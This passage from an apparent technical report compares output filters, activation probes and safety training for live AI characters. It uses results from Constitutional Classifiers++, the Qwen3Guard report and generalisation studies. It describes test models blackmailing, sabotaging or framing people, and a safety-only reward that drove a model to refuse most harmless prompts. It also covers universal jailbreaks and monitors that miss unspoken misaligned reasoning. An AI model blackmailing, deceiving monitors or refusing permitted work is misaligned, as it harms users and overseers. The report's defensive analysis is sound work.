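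| | Separate guard model | Guard that reads activations | Training the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | Extra on every reply | Very little on every reply | High for each new version, then none |
| Delay | The check, plus any time spent filling a buffer | Almost none, unless a second check follows | None |
| When it is too cautious | Cuts a harmless line | Cuts a harmless line | Refuses, or makes the character bland |
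| Fixing a new problem | Minutes for a word list, longer for a guard | New examples and a short training run | Retraining and retesting the whole model |
| Use with a rented model | Yes | Only if the provider builds it in | Only as far as the provider allows |
| Typical failure | Someone leaves it off, or an attack gets past it | It stops working when the model changes | The model behaves badly in unfamiliar situations |

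### What a filter adds to the computing bill

How much computation a separate guard needs depends on how much text it rereads. SentGuard's average test response has 160 tokens in 16 chunks. A guard that starts from scratch at each check reads 10 tokens, then 20, and so on up to 160, or 1,360 in total. A guard that stores its earlier calculations reads each token only once.

The computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's number of parameters, and SentGuard has about four billion. It would add about 49% to the computation of a generating model with 70 billion parameters if it started from scratch, and about 6% if it stored its earlier work. For a model with eight billion parameters, it would add 425% and 50% respectively. These figures are rough because they leave out the user's question and the guard's written verdicts, and because processors process input text more efficiently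 than they generate new text. But they suggest that filtering adds relatively more computation for the small, fast models that suit live conversation.

Stopping unsafe responses early recovers little of this. If one response in 1,000 is unsafe and the average length is 160 tokens, the 64 to 451 tokens that Yu and colleagues saved per unsafe response are 0.04% to 0.28% of all the tokens the model generates. The saving is substantial only when a large share of responses are unsafe, as they might be during an organised attack.

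Training takes a fixed amount of computation, so the amount per reply falls as the audience grows. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one. Training on three million tokens, the size of one successful dataset described below, would therefore take about as much computation as generating nine million. An AI streamer that gives 240 replies an hour, each 50 tokens long, would take 750 hours to generate that many.

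A filter that added 1% to the streamer's computation would have to run for 75,000 hours of shows to use as much computation as that training. In a game with 10,000 such characters talking at once, it would reach that total in seven and a half hours. This comparison understates the resources training needs, because it leaves out writing the examples, running experiments that fail and testing the new model.

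### Reading the model's own activations

A language model's activations represent the text so far, and the system normally discards them once the model has finished with them. A linear probe, the simplest guard of this kind, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The function σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1.

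The probe is fast because it uses activations that the generating model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, for which a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Yu and colleagues list other guards that reuse a model's hidden states, or activations, including ShieldHead, Kelp and Disentangled Safety Adapters, all from 2025. ShieldHead adds a small classifier, while Kelp tracks how the hidden states change as the reply grows. Disentangled Safety Adapters are small add-on networks that can also steer the model towards safer text.

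All of these guards need access to the generating model's activations. If a developer rents a model through an interface that returns only text, only the provider can add such a guard. Someone who runs an open model can add one, but will generally need to retrain it after changing models, because activations don't correspond between models. A show that switches to a backup model would therefore need a second probe, while a text filter can check both models without modification.

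Training a probe for streaming raises the familiar problem of unfinished text. If every token carries the verdict on the whole reply, a harmless opening gets too high a score whenever some of the replies that share it turn harmful. Anthropic's researchers avoided this by giving each position t a weight that depends on its score z_t:

weight at t = exp(z_t/τ) / (sum of exp(z/τ) over all positions)

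The constant τ controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. With τ = 1 and three positions that score −3, −2 and 3, the last receives 99% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the opening of a harmful reply as harmless with almost no penalty, but it receives a large penalty for a confident flag in a harmless reply. The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single high score would not stop a reply.

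The best probe missed roughly 1.4% of the successful attacks in about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, nearly matching a guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. But the probe flagged more of the harmless scientific requests than the guard did, so it was better suited to selecting exchanges for a second check than to blocking them.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's finished system works in that way. The probe monitors every exchange as the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, the Haiku-based classifier reads the question and the reply together. The system then combines their raw scores:

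final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The researchers ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. The table compares it with three earlier designs. A serious weakness is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

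| Design | Computing cost, first design = 100 | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first Constitutional Classifiers. The percentage would be higher for a smaller generating model, because the second classifier would still be the same size.

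Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one serious weakness, and nobody got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. This is a strong result, but one discovery is too few to rank the designs confidently. If the final system had been no better than the separate classifiers, the expected number of discoveries would have been 3.7, with about a 12% chance of one or none. But experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the design with a small classifier followed by a larger one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

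At 240 replies an hour, a refusal rate of 0.05% means about one stop every eight hours, which is better than the target of one wrongful stop every three hours. But most conversations have nothing to do with weapons. A filter for cruelty or bigotry has to classify borderline jokes all evening, so its false-alarm rate could be far higher with the same amount of computing.

A filter also needs upkeep, since attackers keep looking for weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system to attack its own classifiers, meant to at least match the combined findings of hundreds of paid testers. It completed the project in October 2026, after comparing the system with reward programmes for its biological weapons classifiers. A small studio can't work on that scale, so it may be better off with a maintained commercial filter and a short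 list of its own rules.

### Using a guard's verdict to train the model

A guard model can also help train the generating model, so there is less to filter. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an experiment with Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model with four billion parameters. The team used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward, and tried two ways of setting the reward.

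Under the safety-only reward, a response scored 1 if the guard classified both the reply and any reasoning before it as safe, and 0 otherwise. A refusal is nearly always safe, so the model could get the maximum reward by refusing everything.

The mixed reward added a second model that rated helpfulness. If s is the helpfulness score, the reward was:

- for an unsafe response, s or −10, whichever is lower
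- for a refusal, s or −5, whichever is lower
- for any other response, s

A refusal would usually earn a higher reward than a harmful answer, but a safe and useful answer would earn a higher reward than either. The table gives the results with the model's reasoning mode off. Two models judged safety, and neither had played a part in setting the reward. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests.

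| Training | Safe, according to WildGuard | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Refused | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Safety-only reward | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Mixed reward | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. A model that refused every harmful prompt and no others would refuse 90.5% of the set. If the 96.6% refusal rate covers the whole set, the model trained for safety alone must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts.

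The mixed reward did little harm to quality. With reasoning on, the WildGuard safety rate rose from 59.0% to 97.4% and the Arena-Hard win rate from 13.7% to 16.6%. The largest loss was on GPQA, a test of advanced scientific knowledge, where the score fell from 55.9 to 51.2.

The low refusal rate is promising for a performer because it suggests that the model usually gave a safe response instead of refusing. An operator who can train a model could replace the helpfulness score with one for humour or staying in character. That score would need careful testing, since a model trained to get high comedy scores from an automatic judge may not amuse an audience.

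### Does good behaviour carry over to new situations?

No training set can include everything viewers will say, so the value of training depends on how well it carries over to situations the developer didn't foresee. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with older Claude models. The tests placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

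Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

Another training set contained conversations in which users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the model gave thoughtful answers. At three million tokens, it was far smaller than the set of near copies of the test, but it worked just as well. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, while training on the near copies had improved the test score without a similar improvement elsewhere.

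In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In further tests, the benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

For a live character, this suggests that training on corrected versions of last month's lapses may fix little beyond those lapses. Examples that show the character acting for clear reasons would probably carry over better to new situations. The evidence is indirect because it concerns blackmail by an AI agent, which is very different from a cruel joke.

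Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model then relies less on its safety training and more on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. A streamer's character always has its own name and personality, so the developer's safety training may be less effective for it than for the standard assistant.

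Identical alignment training can also give two models different values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found this in *Model Spec Midtraining* when they first trained each model on documents about a different specification of how a model should behave.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic about current training methods. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, where some methods carried over and others didn't. A developer can find out which methods carry over only by testing the model in situations unlike its training.

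Lindsey also cautions against relying on activations instead. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Their task is harder than the weapons probe's because they must detect misaligned reasoning that the model never puts into words. A live character's most obvious lapses are in what it says aloud, and a text filter can at least detect those.

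### The case for each, and for using both

Training can improve a reply, whereas a filter can only remove or replace it. When a viewer asked Neuro-sama about the Holocaust, a better-trained model could have said plainly that it happened, while even a perfect filter would have left the question unanswered. Training also covers the first words of a reply, which a filter can check only by delaying them. It also avoids interruptions that reveal to the audience what the character nearly said.

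Filters are easier to control than trained behavior. An operator can add a rule during a show, apply it to a rented model and remove it the next day if it blocks too many jokes. Yu and colleagues point out that SentGuard requires no change to the model it guards. A filter can also record what it blocks. An operator who relies on training alone has no such record and may not learn about a gap in the training until the audience hears the result.

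Filtering and training also fail differently. A quick test before the show can reveal that a filter is missing, as it was on *Nothing, Forever*. An operator can't accidentally switch off a model's training, but can lose it by changing models. A trained model's failures tend to be scattered across unusual situations, so no short test will find them all.

These differences are a good reason to use both training and filtering. Training reduces the number of harmful replies, and the filter catches some of the rest and lets the operator fix problems quickly. The filter's log can supply examples for the next round of training, but it contains only what the filter caught, so the operator also needs reports from viewers and a sample of the replies that went through.

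As training makes harmful replies rarer, a smaller share of the filter's stops are correct. If a filter catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly stops 0.1% of harmless ones, nearly half of its stops are correct when one reply in 1,000 is harmful, but only 8% are when training reduces that to one in 10,000. The filter wrongly stops about as many replies as before but catches far fewer harmful ones, so the operator may reasonably choose a higher threshold.

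### When do two layers multiply protection?

Like several filters in a row, training and a filter multiply each other's protection only if their misses are independent. The filter would have to catch as large a share of the harmful replies that survive training as it would have caught before. In general, if one layer misses a share a of the harmful cases and another misses a share b, then

share missed by both = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

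where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a and b both at 10%, the result depends heavily on ρ.

| Correlation between misses | Missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% |
| 1 (identical) | 10% |

If each layer tends to catch what the other misses, the figure can fall below 1%. But training and filtering may well catch many of the same cases, because the most obvious harm is the easiest for both to prevent, and the figure would then be above 1%.

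The Qwen3-4B results are a warning that a live filter may catch a smaller share of unsafe responses after the model is trained. Suppose Qwen3-235B's verdicts are correct and WildGuard is the filter. Before training, 52.5% of responses were unsafe and WildGuard flagged 35.3%, so it could have caught up to 67% of the unsafe ones. After training with the mixed reward, 13.5% were unsafe and WildGuard flagged 1.9%, so it could have caught at most 14% of them.

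Multiplying the two layers' success rates would have greatly underestimated how many unsafe responses got through. If WildGuard had kept its best possible catch rate of 67%, about 4.4% of responses would have been unsafe and unflagged after training, but the actual figure was at least 11.6%. Some of the gap may reflect a stricter standard in the larger model rather than real misses by WildGuard. Even so, an operator should measure a filter on the model it will guard, after that model is trained. It would also be unwise to use the same guard for the training reward and the live filter, because the training favours harmful replies that the guard misclassifies as safe.

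*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that combining a probe with a text classifier reduced successful attacks more than combining two separate text classifiers. The scores of the probe and the text classifier were also less closely correlated on the attackers' exchanges than those of the two text classifiers. The probe was trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably comes from its input. The lower correlation doesn't prove that the misses are independent.

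The rule for combining two checks also matters. The table assumes independent checks that each miss 10% of harmful replies and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 10% | 1% |
| Stop if either check flags the reply | 1% | 1.99% |
| Stop only if both checks flag it | 19% | 0.01% |

Adding filters that can each stop a reply makes a show safer but interrupts it more often. Requiring filters to agree before stopping a reply reduces interruptions but lets more unsafe replies through. Anthropic's system shares some of that weakness, because its second classifier never checks exchanges that the probe passes. Anthropic compensates by setting the probe's threshold low enough to escalate about a hundred times as much traffic as the system finally refuses.

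To measure how often training and filtering both fail, an operator can collect harmful replies from the trained model during testing, run each one through every filter, and count those that no filter flags.
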